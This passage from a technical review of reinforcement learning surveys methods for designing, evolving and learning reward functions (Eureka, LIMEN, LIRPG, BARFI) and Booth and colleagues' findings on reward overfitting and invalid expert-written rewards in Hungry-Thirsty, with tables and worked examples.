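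In the medium gridworld, the agent has to put one object next to another but observes only the seven-by-seven patch around itself. Searching over rewards alone led to 19 per cent success there and 1 per cent in the hard gridworld, while the joint search over rewards and observations reached 99 and 85 per cent. The arm's raw observations were already good enough, so searching over observations alone achieved nothing, while searching over rewards alone reached 70 per cent. The joint search reached only 45 per cent, which Jaswal and colleagues attribute to needlessly complicated observations. Searching over both is safer when nobody knows whether the rewards or the observations are limiting the agent, but it can reduce performance when the observations were already fine.

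### Fitness gained per full training

Dividing the gain in success by the number of full trainings gives a rough measure of efficiency:

| Search | Starting point (%) | Result (%) | Full trainings | Points per training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoNav, crowd navigation | 89.4 (hand-written reward) | 93.2 | 24 | 0.16 |
| R2E, Pen | 38.7 (first 16 candidates) | 89.7 | 64 more | 0.80 |
| ARBO, ten two-handed tasks | 1.4 (success-only reward) | 91.8 | 128 | 0.71 |
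| Eureka, same ten tasks | 1.4 (success-only reward) | 79.2 | 128 | 0.61 |
| LIMEN, hard gridworld | near 0 (success-only reward) | 85 | up to 90 | about 0.9 |

The last column can't be used to rank the systems because their starting points differ so much. EvoNav began with a reward that already worked and had fewer than 11 points left to gain. Its first two stages gained 3.6 of those points without any full training runs, and the last stage gained about 0.01 points per run.

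Comparisons within one study are more informative, and Chang and colleagues provide the best set by varying the number of rounds and the number of candidates per round:

| Rounds × candidates | Trainings | Success on Pen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 38.7 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 60.5 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 75.5 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 65.2 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 89.7 |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 91.7 |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 95.3 |

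Five rounds of eight trainings beat three rounds of 16, despite using fewer trainings in total, and the same was true on the other two tasks tested. Each round lets the language model respond to new results, so splitting a budget into more rounds seems to produce better rewards, though it takes longer because rounds can't run in parallel. The gain from adding rounds falls quickly, from 0.77 points per training between three and five rounds to 0.06 between five and seven.

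All of these yields are probably too high, because each search picks the candidate with the highest score, and that score is partly luck. Li and colleagues scored every candidate with a single random seed. LIMEN's best design for the robot arm scored 67 per cent during the search but 45 per cent when Jaswal and colleagues retrained it from ten new seeds. Luck also affects whole searches. When Jaswal and colleagues repeated the search on the hard gridworld five times, two runs reached 76 and 69 per cent and three stayed below 10 per cent. The average is below 35 per cent, and using it would cut LIMEN's yield in the table by more than half.

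### The fitness function is still hand-written

A language model can take over writing rewards, but each of these searches still depends on a person's definition of success. The rules in EvoNav's first stage, for example, put progress ahead of avoiding collisions, so a robot that gets further before it hits someone outranks one that stops safely a little earlier. Somebody had to choose that order, even though Zhao and colleagues say the rules follow directly from their evaluation measures and need no expert.

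Ma and colleagues tried replacing the automatic reflection with a person's comments. Someone watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and described what to correct, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The humanoid trained this way ran slightly slower than the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward, but with a steadier gait. A large majority of the 20 people who watched videos of both preferred the one trained with human comments. This is encouraging, though it covers only one behaviour. ARBO has no such human check, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its text records can't show when a robot scores well by moving unnaturally.

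### Badly scaled and exploitable terms

Eureka's revised program for turning an object still contains a mistake. Its penalty for spinning peaks at nearly 0.2 just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster, to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. An agent can therefore avoid almost all of the penalty by spinning the object faster. Selection by fitness acts on whole programs, so a faulty term can remain in a program that scores well overall.

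People make the same kind of mistake. The seed reward printed in *EvoNav* is supposed to encourage progress, but its formula measures distance from the start and ignores the goal. An agent that stands still five metres from the start earns 10 in every frame, which equals the one-time reward for reaching the goal.

Reward reflection is the remedy with the clearest measured effect: Eureka's performance fell by 28.6 per cent without it. R2E assigns repairs to the Guardian. On a robot-hand task, the Guardian's rewards averaged 18.8 and the Explorer's 4.9, but the Guardian would be expected to score higher because it starts from the best reward in the pool. Removing the Guardian caused a substantial drop in performance on another robot-hand task, which is stronger evidence that it helps.

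Some faults come from how a reward function combines its terms. One of LIMEN's early rewards for the four-legged robot multiplied the reward for staying in position by a measure of how upright the robot was, so a robot that had tipped over earned almost nothing for moving back towards its place. A later version dropped the multiplication and added better observations, and the success rate rose from 32 to 55 per cent.

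### Cheap tests that rank candidates wrongly

EvoNav's first stage compares reward functions only on recorded routes. If no recorded robot went in circles, a reward function that encourages circling can still get a perfect score, and the flaw will appear only when an agent trains on it. The second stage's short training runs might also miss the flaw if 8,000 steps are too few for the agent to learn to circle.

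Zhao and colleagues assume that rewards that rank highly in one stage will rank highly in the next, and say that a rank correlation above 0.5 indicates useful guidance. They show that scores have similar distributions across stages, but this doesn't test the assumption. Three candidates that score 70, 80 and 90 in short training runs and 90, 80 and 70 in full ones have identical distributions and opposite rankings. The rise to 92.93 per cent after the second stage is better evidence that the low-compute tests work. Ranking errors between stages also do limited damage in EvoNav, because all eight candidates go through to full training.

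LIMEN uses a more lenient filter in its gridworlds. It trains an agent on each candidate reward in a shortened run, at least half the normal length, and keeps the candidate if the agent's success rate exceeds a threshold of 1 to 5 per cent. Such a low threshold should reject mostly hopeless candidates, but it could also reject a reward under which the agent learns slowly at first. Jaswal and colleagues don't measure how often that happens, and they skip the filter for both robots.

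### Recalled reward code

Ma and colleagues thought it unlikely that GPT-4 did well on the public benchmarks because it had already seen their reward functions. Its training data ended in September 2021, before or around the time the benchmarks came out. They also found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones. A few correlated negatively and still performed much better than those, which copying can't explain.

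The argument from dates no longer works, because the reward code for both of Eureka's benchmarks has been public for years and later studies used much newer models. Chang and colleagues used one on tasks from both benchmarks, and Li and colleagues used one on Bi-DexHands. Within each study, every method used the same language model, so recalling the public code might help them all about equally. Recall would be more of a problem for comparisons with human-written rewards.

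The best remedy is to use new tasks, as Jaswal and colleagues did. They also had the language model write 30 designs for each of four tasks without feedback. These designs averaged 2.1 per cent success in the medium gridworld and 0.8 per cent in the hard one, while the best designs from LIMEN's searches reached 97 and 76 per cent. On the robot tasks, they averaged 21.5 per cent for recovering from shoves and 10.9 per cent for the arm, while LIMEN's best reached 55 and 67 per cent. Even the best of the 30 designs, a fairer comparison than the average, fell far short on every task. Whatever the model had memorized was not enough without feedback from training. Chang and colleagues saw something similar on a public benchmark, where the first round of rewards for a two-handed lifting task scored zero and later rounds solved it.

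## Learning a reward function by gradient

Genetic searches and language models improve reward functions by trial and error. If the designer can write down the agent's learning rule and differentiate it, a single lifetime can provide both a score and the direction in which to change each number in the reward function to raise fitness.

The calculation follows a chain of effects. A change in the reward changes the agent's next policy update, and the updated policy earns a different fitness. If η stands for the reward function's parameters, θ′ for the policy's parameters after the update and F for fitness, the chain rule of calculus gives

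dF/dη = dF/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

Researchers call the result a meta-gradient.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent chooses between a left and a right button. The left button has an extrinsic reward of 1 and the right button has 0, but the agent learns only from intrinsic rewards, r_L and r_R, which both start at 0. Its policy has a single parameter, θ, and it presses the left button with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

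which is the soft-max rule for two actions. At the start θ is 0, so each button has a probability of 0.5.

A policy-gradient learner moves θ in the direction that raises its expected reward. The expected intrinsic reward is p r_L + (1 − p) r_R, which changes with θ at a rate of p(1 − p)(r_L − r_R). With a step size of 1, the update is

θ′ = θ + p(1 − p)(r_L − r_R)

As long as the two rewards are equal, θ stays at 0 and the agent learns nothing. But p(1 − p) is 0.25, so each unit added to r_L would raise θ′ by 0.25, and each unit added to r_R would lower it by 0.25. Fitness is the extrinsic reward the agent can expect after the update, which here equals its new probability of pressing left. That probability also rises by 0.25 for each unit of θ′. Multiplying the two rates gives

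dF/dr_L = 0.25 × 0.25 = +0.0625

dF/dr_R = 0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.0625

The outer loop should therefore raise the reward for the left button and lower the reward for the right one. Raising r_L to 0.1 would move θ to 0.025 and increase the probability of pressing left to about 0.506, which matches the gain calculated from the gradient.

The gradient shrinks once the agent has settled on a button. If it presses right 99 per cent of the time, both rates fall to 0.0099 and their product is about 640 times smaller than before. An outer loop that follows the gradient will then correct the agent very slowly.

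### Working backwards through a lifetime

A real agent makes thousands of updates in a lifetime, and each one affects all the later ones. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) applied the chain rule to the whole sequence of updates. Their agent used a form of Sarsa with a soft-max policy, and its reward function stayed fixed during each lifetime. After each lifetime, their program worked backwards from the last step to the first, much as engineers do when training recurrent neural networks.

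At each step, the program calculated how much the final fitness would have changed if the Q-table or the action probabilities had been slightly different. A higher reward raises an entry in the Q-table, a higher entry makes an action more likely, and that action leads to more or less fitness. To estimate how much each action affected fitness, Dabney and Barto kept a second table that they updated in the same way as the Q-table, but with future fitness in place of future reward. The program then added up the contributions for every reward, adjusted the reward function and started another lifetime.

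They first tested the method in a three-room gridworld with a fixed goal, starting from random negative rewards. After 25 lifetimes, the learned reward function did as well as a shaping reward that used the optimal values as its potential. Computing those values took a separate run of 200,000 steps.

Dabney and Barto used the optimal values directly as rewards in the same gridworld. This did no better than the random negative rewards, and the agent spent most of its time at a single square that was not the goal. They infer that it had found a loop of rewarding squares. The forager's three-by-three grid shows how this can happen if the reward for each move is the optimal value of the square it leads to, and the reward for reaching the food is 1. From a square beside the food, eating is worth 1, but stepping away and back forever gives rewards of 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1 and so on, which are worth about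 9.5 after discounting.

In Hungry-Thirsty, the method needed more than 100 lifetimes, but these took minutes, while exhaustive or genetic search would take hours. The learned reward function was almost as good as the best one from Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, and slightly worse than a simple hand-written reward that a designer could have guessed, which gave 1 for a meal and −0.1 for everything else.

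Boxes gave a better result after only 30 lifetimes:

| Reward function | Total fitness |
|---|---|
| Learned by gradient | 13,833 |
| Best from exhaustive search | 13,374 |
| Simple hand-written | 11,847 |

The gradient method's lead over exhaustive search is about 3 per cent. Its agents collected food quickly in some layouts and failed to learn in others, so they were ahead early in life but ended with a lower average rate of eating. Dabney and Barto point out that total fitness, which they had chosen to maximise, favours early gains over a higher final rate.

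Dabney and Barto also argue that waiting beside one box is the best policy in Boxes, although Singh and colleagues had designed it so that visiting both would be better. They give a probability of 0.684 that an open box closes before the agent could reach the other one, though their formula gives about 0.57. But the average time per meal matters more. A wait lasts ten steps on average, and half of the layouts put the boxes only five or seven steps apart, so the best policy probably depends on the layout.

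When an agent gains no fitness in its lifetime, there is no gradient to follow. In Hungry-Thirsty, an agent with random rewards was very unlikely to eat within a reasonable time. When an agent gained no fitness, Dabney and Barto changed the reward function by a partly random step that lowered the reward most for the moves the agent had made most often. They found that the space of reward functions has many local peaks, where every small change lowers fitness although a better reward function exists elsewhere. A gradient method stops at such a peak, while a genetic search with a varied population has a better chance of finding a higher one.

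### From planners to learning agents

In the same year, Sorg, Lewis and Singh published their method for adjusting a reward by gradient ascent during an agent's life. Their agent planned by looking ahead with a model of its world, and only the reward function changed with experience. The agent's choices depended smoothly on the reward, so the program could differentiate the planning process. In 2016 Guo and colleagues extended the method to Atari games, where the learned reward served as a bonus in a tree search over images.

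The method didn't apply to agents that learn a policy. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced an algorithm for these agents, called LIRPG. One neural network holds the policy and another computes an intrinsic reward from the current observation and action. After each stretch of play, the algorithm updates the policy to raise a weighted sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward. It then updates the intrinsic reward to raise the extrinsic reward the new policy earns. This is the two-button calculation with networks in place of single numbers.

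Strictly, measuring the new policy's performance requires a new episode. To reduce the amount of data needed, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and reweight its actions. If the new policy gives an action a probability of 0.6 and the old one gave it 0.5, the action gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

Adding LIRPG to a standard agent improved its score on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10 per cent on nine. Each run trained for 50 million steps. However, the plotted LIRPG results were the best from a search over two extra settings with up to 24 combinations, while the standard agent kept its default settings, so some of the advantage may come from the search. On 13 of the games, LIRPG also beat an agent that received a small constant bonus for staying alive.

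The evidence from simulated robots is fairer, because Zheng and colleagues used the same settings for all five. They made the tasks harder by delivering the accumulated extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. LIRPG improved learning for four of the robots and made it worse for the fifth, a four-legged "ant". When the researchers trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone, three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The learned reward must therefore contain much information about the task, since a bonus for staying alive would never teach a robot to move forward.

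### A reward learned over whole lifetimes

LIRPG optimizes its reward only for the effect on the next update, and it does so within a single lifetime on a single task. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) returns to the setting of the optimal reward equation, where each lifetime starts with a random policy and a new task. The agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone, and its fitness is the extrinsic reward it collects over the lifetime.

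The critic in this method is a recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of what has happened since the lifetime began, including past episodes and their extrinsic rewards. It can therefore give different rewards for the same action at different times. Zheng and colleagues tested the method in four small gridworld tasks.

In Random ABC, a five-by-five room contains three objects, A, B and C, and touching one ends the episode. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, the program draws A's value from between −1 and 1, B's from between −0.5 and 0, and C's from between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average, or 12.5 in a lifetime. A first visit to A earns 0 on average, which is less than a visit to C. But an agent that tries A and C once each, then sticks with the better one, averages about 0.40 in each of the remaining 48 episodes, for a lifetime total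 of about 19.

The learned reward produced nearly this behaviour. It encouraged the agent to visit A, then C, and then return to whichever had been worth more, and it discouraged visits to B throughout. The policy can carry information about the objects' values from one episode to the next only through its training, but the critic keeps that information and uses it to guide the policy.

In Empty Rooms, a hidden goal stays in one place for a whole lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to go straight there. Bonuses based on visit counts or prediction error also encouraged exploration, but they kept doing so after the agent had found the goal. The system learned to reward novelty without a designer specifying it, because searching new squares raised fitness, and it stopped rewarding novelty once further searching no longer helped.

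In Key-Box, the agent has to pick up a key before it can open any of three boxes, and the positions of all the objects change every episode. The environment has more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, but those with the learned reward came close to the best exploration strategy.

The last task swapped the values of A and C every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the critic began to penalize the agent for going to the object that was still better. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted faster after the swap. The reward briefly conflicts with the task, but this raises fitness over the lifetime. The early penalty relies on swaps coming at the same times in every training lifetime, and it would presumably not start before a swap at an irregular time.

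In ablation experiments, a critic that saw only the current step did much worse, since all four tasks require some record of the past. Evaluating the learned reward by the return from each episode, rather than from the whole lifetime, lowered performance in every task except Empty Rooms. In Random ABC, for example, a disappointing visit to A counts as a loss under the episodic measure, even though the visit reveals that C is better.

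Zheng and colleagues then gave the reward function for Random ABC to agents it had not been trained with. The reward function still worked when they reversed the directions of the agent's movements, added diagonal moves, or replaced the actor-critic learner with Q-learning. They explain that the reward depends on how the agent's situation changes rather than on which action caused the change.

Two comparison methods, RL² and MAML, transfer a policy instead of a reward. RL² trains a recurrent policy to adapt during its lifetime, and MAML finds starting parameters from which a policy can learn quickly. When nothing changed, RL² did better than the learned reward because its policy could already move around the grid. When movements were reversed, both policy methods did badly. The learned reward's transfer to a Q-learner is some evidence against reward overfitting, though it comes from a single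 room with 25 squares.

### Blending in a designer's heuristic

The methods so far learn a reward with no advice from the designer. In practice, designers often have a reliable reward for finishing the task and a shaping heuristic that may mislead the agent. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, call the first the primary reward and the second the auxiliary reward. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on a blend:

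r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r_primary(s, a) + φ₃(s) r_auxiliary(s, a)

The outer loop learns all three φ terms. φ₂ and φ₃ weight the primary and heuristic rewards in each state, and φ₁ adds a separate reward. The outer loop evaluates the blend only by the primary reward that the trained agent earns, so it can reduce φ₃ to zero, or make it negative, wherever the heuristic reward encourages bad actions. It also learns the agent's discount factor, with a penalty for high values. This penalty favours blends that reward good actions promptly, because they work even when the agent gives little weight to later rewards.

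Researchers call this arrangement bi-level optimisation. Instead of tracing individual updates, BARFI assumes that the inner loop has run until the policy stops changing, so that the average update, Δ, is zero. If the blend then changes slightly, the policy must shift by just enough to make the update zero again:

dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ × ∂Δ/∂φ

In the two-button example, suppose the learner's objective also includes a penalty of 0.05θ², which discourages extreme policies and adds −0.1θ to each update. When the two rewards are equal, adding a unit to r_L raises the update by 0.25, while adding a unit to θ lowers it by 0.1. The learner therefore settles at a θ that is 2.5 higher for each unit added to r_L, and the gradient of fitness is 0.25 × 2.5, or 0.625. This is ten times the value for a single update because it includes the effect of all later updates.

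Without the penalty, the formula would divide by zero. Even a tiny advantage for the left button would eventually lead the agent to press it every time, so its final policy would jump instead of shifting smoothly. Gupta and colleagues add penalties to the inner loop for this reason.

They tested good and bad heuristics on two standard problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the maximum score is 500. In mountain car, a perfect score is about 1.

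| Method | CartPole, good heuristic | CartPole, bad heuristic | Mountain car, good heuristic | Mountain car, partly good heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adding the two rewards | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Shaping with the heuristic | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The bad heuristic in CartPole rewarded the agent for copying a policy that performs poorly. Adding this heuristic to the primary reward ruined learning, while BARFI performed only slightly worse with it. With a good heuristic, simple addition did as well as BARFI or slightly better, so BARFI mainly protects against bad heuristics.

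The bottom row isn't evidence against potential-based shaping, because these heuristics reward particular actions and the shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state. With a potential for each action, the shaping sum subtracts that action's potential from its return. A heuristic therefore makes the actions it favors look worse, and these are good actions if the heuristic is good and bad actions if it is bad. This fits the surprising pair of results in CartPole.

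One gridworld had a trap like the forager's bonus square. The heuristic gave a reward of 50 for entering the central square, and reaching the goal gave 100. BARFI learned a weight for the central square that turned the bonus into a penalty. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Gupta and colleagues made the effort penalty four times as large. Agents trained on the plain sum of the task reward and this penalty stopped making progress, but BARFI's agents still learned.

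BARFI takes the primary reward as given, so if that reward is faulty, the outer loop may suppress a heuristic that was closer to what the designer intended.

### Truncation, noise and memory

A meta-gradient through many updates multiplies many rates of change together, so it tends to vanish or explode. In Dabney and Barto's method, each later revision of a Q-table entry multiplies the direct influence of an earlier reward by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, only about 0.5% of that influence remains after 50 revisions. The soft-max step can make the gradient explode because it divides by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a small change in a Q-value can change the action probabilities by 25 times as much. Dabney and Barto saw both problems in their experiments.

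Memory also limits how far back the calculation can go, because the program must store the intermediate results of every update. For a policy with a million parameters, keeping a copy from each of 1,000 updates takes about four gigabytes. Gupta and colleagues also built a version of BARFI that traced every update, but its memory and computing needs grew with the number of updates until they became impractical. The standard version needs memory only in proportion to the number of parameters. It avoids inverting a huge matrix by approximating the inverse with a series. For a single number, the first four terms of the same series approximate 1/0.5 as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or 1.875, close to the exact value of 2. The standard version saves this memory by assuming that the policy has settled, which is only roughly true because BARFI stops the inner loop after a fixed number of updates.

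The other common solution is to truncate the calculation. LIRPG traces one update and the lifetime method of 2020 traces five, although a lifetime in Key-Box can include more than 31,000. If truncation only makes the gradient too small, it does little harm, because the designer can increase the step size. It does more harm when the early and late effects of a reward have opposite signs, as with the first visit to A in Random ABC. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues trained a second recurrent network to predict how much extrinsic reward the rest of the lifetime would bring. They found these predictions crucial for learning across episodes, but errors in the predictions also make the gradient less accurate.

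The remaining problem is noise, because a real learner has to estimate its expected reward from the actions it happens to take. Suppose the two-button agent presses a button, updates its policy and presses again. The estimated gradient for r_L is 0.25 if it pressed left both times and 0 otherwise. The average is the correct 0.0625, but the standard deviation is 0.108. Averaging three such trials brings the standard error down to the size of the gradient. The gradient estimate from a lifetime with thousands of choices is far noisier, and in the 2020 experiments each change to the reward used the average gradient from 64 lifetimes.

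### Treating the learner as a black box

Meta-gradients also require a learner whose updates can be differentiated. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) avoids this requirement by treating the reward function as a second reinforcement learning agent. This agent observes the first agent's experience, and its actions are the rewards it gives. It samples each reward from a bell curve, and PPO shifts the curves towards rewards that were followed by higher extrinsic reward over the first agent's lifetime. This calculation does not depend on how the first agent learns.

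The method needs neither second derivatives nor a record of the first agent's updates, but it can be much noisier than the meta-gradient. In the two-button problem, suppose the critic varies r_L with a standard deviation of 0.2, the starting value used by Pappalardo and colleagues. A reward 0.2 above average raises expected fitness by 0.0125, while the result of a single press has a standard deviation of 0.5. Reducing the standard error to the size of the effect would take about 1,600 trials, compared with three for the meta-gradient. This toy problem favors the meta-gradient, which needs no truncation here. Pappalardo and colleagues leave a direct comparison on real tasks for future work.

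They tested the method on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each new agent had 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained on a detailed hand-written reward, even though the critic received only a signal of success or failure during the test. However, the learned reward had a large advantage because it had already been trained on 50 variations of the same task, using the detailed rewards to measure fitness, while the hand-written reward needed no training.

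The results held for new positions of the door or button but not for new kinds of task. When Pappalardo and colleagues trained the critic on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others, agents using it did better than random behaviour but succeeded far less often than on the training tasks.

### Learning the whole update rule

An outer loop can also adjust parts of a learning algorithm other than the reward. Pappalardo and colleagues used their method to learn an advantage function, which gives PPO a direct measure of how good each action was. PPO normally calculates this by adding up later rewards. The learned advantages did slightly better than the learned rewards, with statistically significant gains for the button task and the ten training tasks. Learning advantages replaces more of the hand-designed algorithm, and the extra freedom this gives the outer loop seems to have helped somewhat.

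Oh and colleagues went much further in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), using the experience of a population of agents in many environments to learn the rule by which an agent updates its policy and predictions. The learned rule outperformed existing ones on the Atari benchmark and beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used to discover it.

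In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) used an evolutionary search instead of gradients to find update rules. A language model rewrote or combined programs that each defined a complete learning rule, and a rule's fitness was the average performance of agents trained with it in five environments. To encourage new ideas, they banned standard components such as adaptive critics and the updates used in Q-learning. Each candidate needed 25 training runs, and one generation took about 30 hours on four A100 processors, so a search of ten generations lasted nearly two weeks.

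The best rules written by GPT-5.2 reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those written by Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.37 to 0.47. Sygkounas and colleagues report that, after further tuning, the evolved rules were competitive with established algorithms such as PPO and SAC. Their fitness measure uses each agent's best score during training, so it favours rules that do well briefly and then become unstable.

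A sufficiently general update rule could do anything a learned intrinsic reward does. For instance, it could make an agent repeat moves that led somewhere new without computing a novelty bonus. But a general rule still needs a reward to define the task, and Sygkounas and colleagues' rules take that reward from the environment. A learned reward can also contain knowledge specific to one family of tasks, such as the need to fetch a key before opening a box. A rule meant for all tasks would not be expected to contain such knowledge.

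RL² stored even that knowledge in a policy instead of a reward, and it learned faster as long as the agent's body and tasks stayed the same. Learning a reward is therefore most useful when several different agents will face the same family of tasks, or when one agent's body or learning algorithm will change. Random ABC, though very small, is still the clearest demonstration of this advantage.

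## Testing whether a reward agrees with fitness

Anyone who has written, evolved or learned a reward function needs to check whether it is valid and whether it is learnable. A reward is valid if the policy that maximises it also maximises fitness. It is learnable if a real learner, trained on it for a limited time, reaches high fitness. Validity depends on the reward, the discount factor and the environment, while learnability also depends on the learner.

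A reward can be learnable without being valid. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the best reward for short-lived agents penalized eating fish, although an agent with enough time would do far better by fishing.

An example of the reverse comes from Hungry-Thirsty, where an agent can't eat while thirsty and fitness counts the steps without hunger. Four numbers can define a reward function here: the rewards for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The fitness-based reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Under [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], a meal earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, because thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. That averages −0.01, while a step without a meal always earns −1. A meal is therefore worth 0.99 more than no meal wherever the food is, so this function ranks policies exactly as fitness does.

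Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, trained 1,000 Q-learners on this function with each of two discount factors. Over 400,000 steps of training, the agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. Optimistic starting values may explain the difference. If the Q-table starts at 0 and nearly every step gives a reward of −1, the agent keeps exploring while its estimates fall towards −5 with the lower discount factor and −100 with the higher one.

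### Reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues wanted to know how common such cases are, because most designers find their rewards by trial and error, which can lead to reward overfitting. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function that way.

Their definition of overfitting follows the one for ordinary machine learning, with learners in place of data. A reward function overfits one learner, or a small set of them, if some other reward function does worse with them but better across a wider range, which can include different algorithms, settings and environments.

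To measure the problem, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. They excluded functions that obviously favoured standing at the water, leaving 5,196. They trained ten Q-learners on each function, for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, and ranked the functions by the total fitness their agents collected during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again.

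They also compared tabular Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. PPO and A2C are actor-critic methods, and DDQN is a form of Q-learning with a network in place of the table. Because these three train slowly, the comparison used only 107 reward functions, all written by people and valid at least in the easier layouts.

| Learners compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
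|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

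The correlation is Kendall's, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two learners put 53.5 per cent of pairs of reward functions in the same order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

These figures are surprisingly low, but some of the disagreement must be noise, because averages over ten agents are uncertain and functions of nearly equal quality will swap ranks by chance. The function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] was one of the most extreme cases. Its average fitness was 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by almost half but was still very large.

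The best function also differed between settings. With a discount factor of 0.99 it was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], and with 0.5 it was [−1, −1, 0, 1]. Booth and colleagues retested the best function for each setting against the top three from another setting, with 1,000 trials each, and it was significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. PPO and A2C were the exceptions among the algorithms, since both did best with the fitness-based reward.

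Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, so not all of that disagreement comes from learning. With a discount factor of 0.5, a meal nine moves away is worth only 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. The comparisons between learning rates avoid this problem, and their correlation is just as low.

These results make many published comparisons harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher tunes a reward with a new algorithm, then removes one of the algorithm's components and sees performance fall. The component may be useful, or the reward, having been tuned for the full algorithm, may not suit the reduced one. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learner, which is in effect Sorg's separation of the reward that evaluates an agent from the one that guides it. They also point out that searches such as Faust and colleagues'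 usually fix the reward before tuning anything else, when it might be better to tune everything together.

### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to solve Hungry-Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 people struggled with the original six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

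To test validity, the researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy collected as much fitness as the best policy for the fitness-based reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water as far apart as possible, the hardest layout, only 14 passed, so 53 per cent of the experts had submitted a reward that failed.

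Expert P25 submitted the reward function [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], and the optimal policy under it is to drink forever. The reasoning behind it sounds sensible. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. Thirst prevents eating, so being hungry but not thirsty gets 0.3, while being thirsty but not hungry gets −0.35.

The trouble is that the agent collects these rewards at every step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance in the small grid, and ignore discounting. If the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, it can eat for ten steps on average before thirst returns. Nine of those steps earn 1, and the last earns −0.35. Compared with drinking, the agent gains

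9 × (1 − 0.3) + (−0.35 − 0.3) = 5.65

The agent then has to walk nine steps back while hungry and thirsty, which gives it 9 × 1.3, or 11.7, less reward than drinking would. Overall, the trip lowers its reward by about 6. The agent also has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again on the way out, in which case it gets no meal.

Another expert, P23, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. By the same arithmetic, eating gains 4.5 and walking back thirsty loses 0.55 per step. The loss is 1.65 if the food is three steps away and 4.95 if it is nine, so the trip yields a net gain only in the easier layout. Booth and colleagues' test gave the same result. P23 had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food.

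Booth and colleagues took notes on what 30 experts said as they designed rewards. 83 per cent talked about how good each state was, but only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up, and the researchers concluded that this way of thinking is the main cause of invalid rewards. Nearly all the experts (97 per cent) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the fitness-based reward.

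The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on every function these experts had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted an expert as having overfit if, with at least one algorithm, a discarded function led to over 20,000 more steps without hunger than the submitted one. By this measure, 15 of the 22 had overfit.

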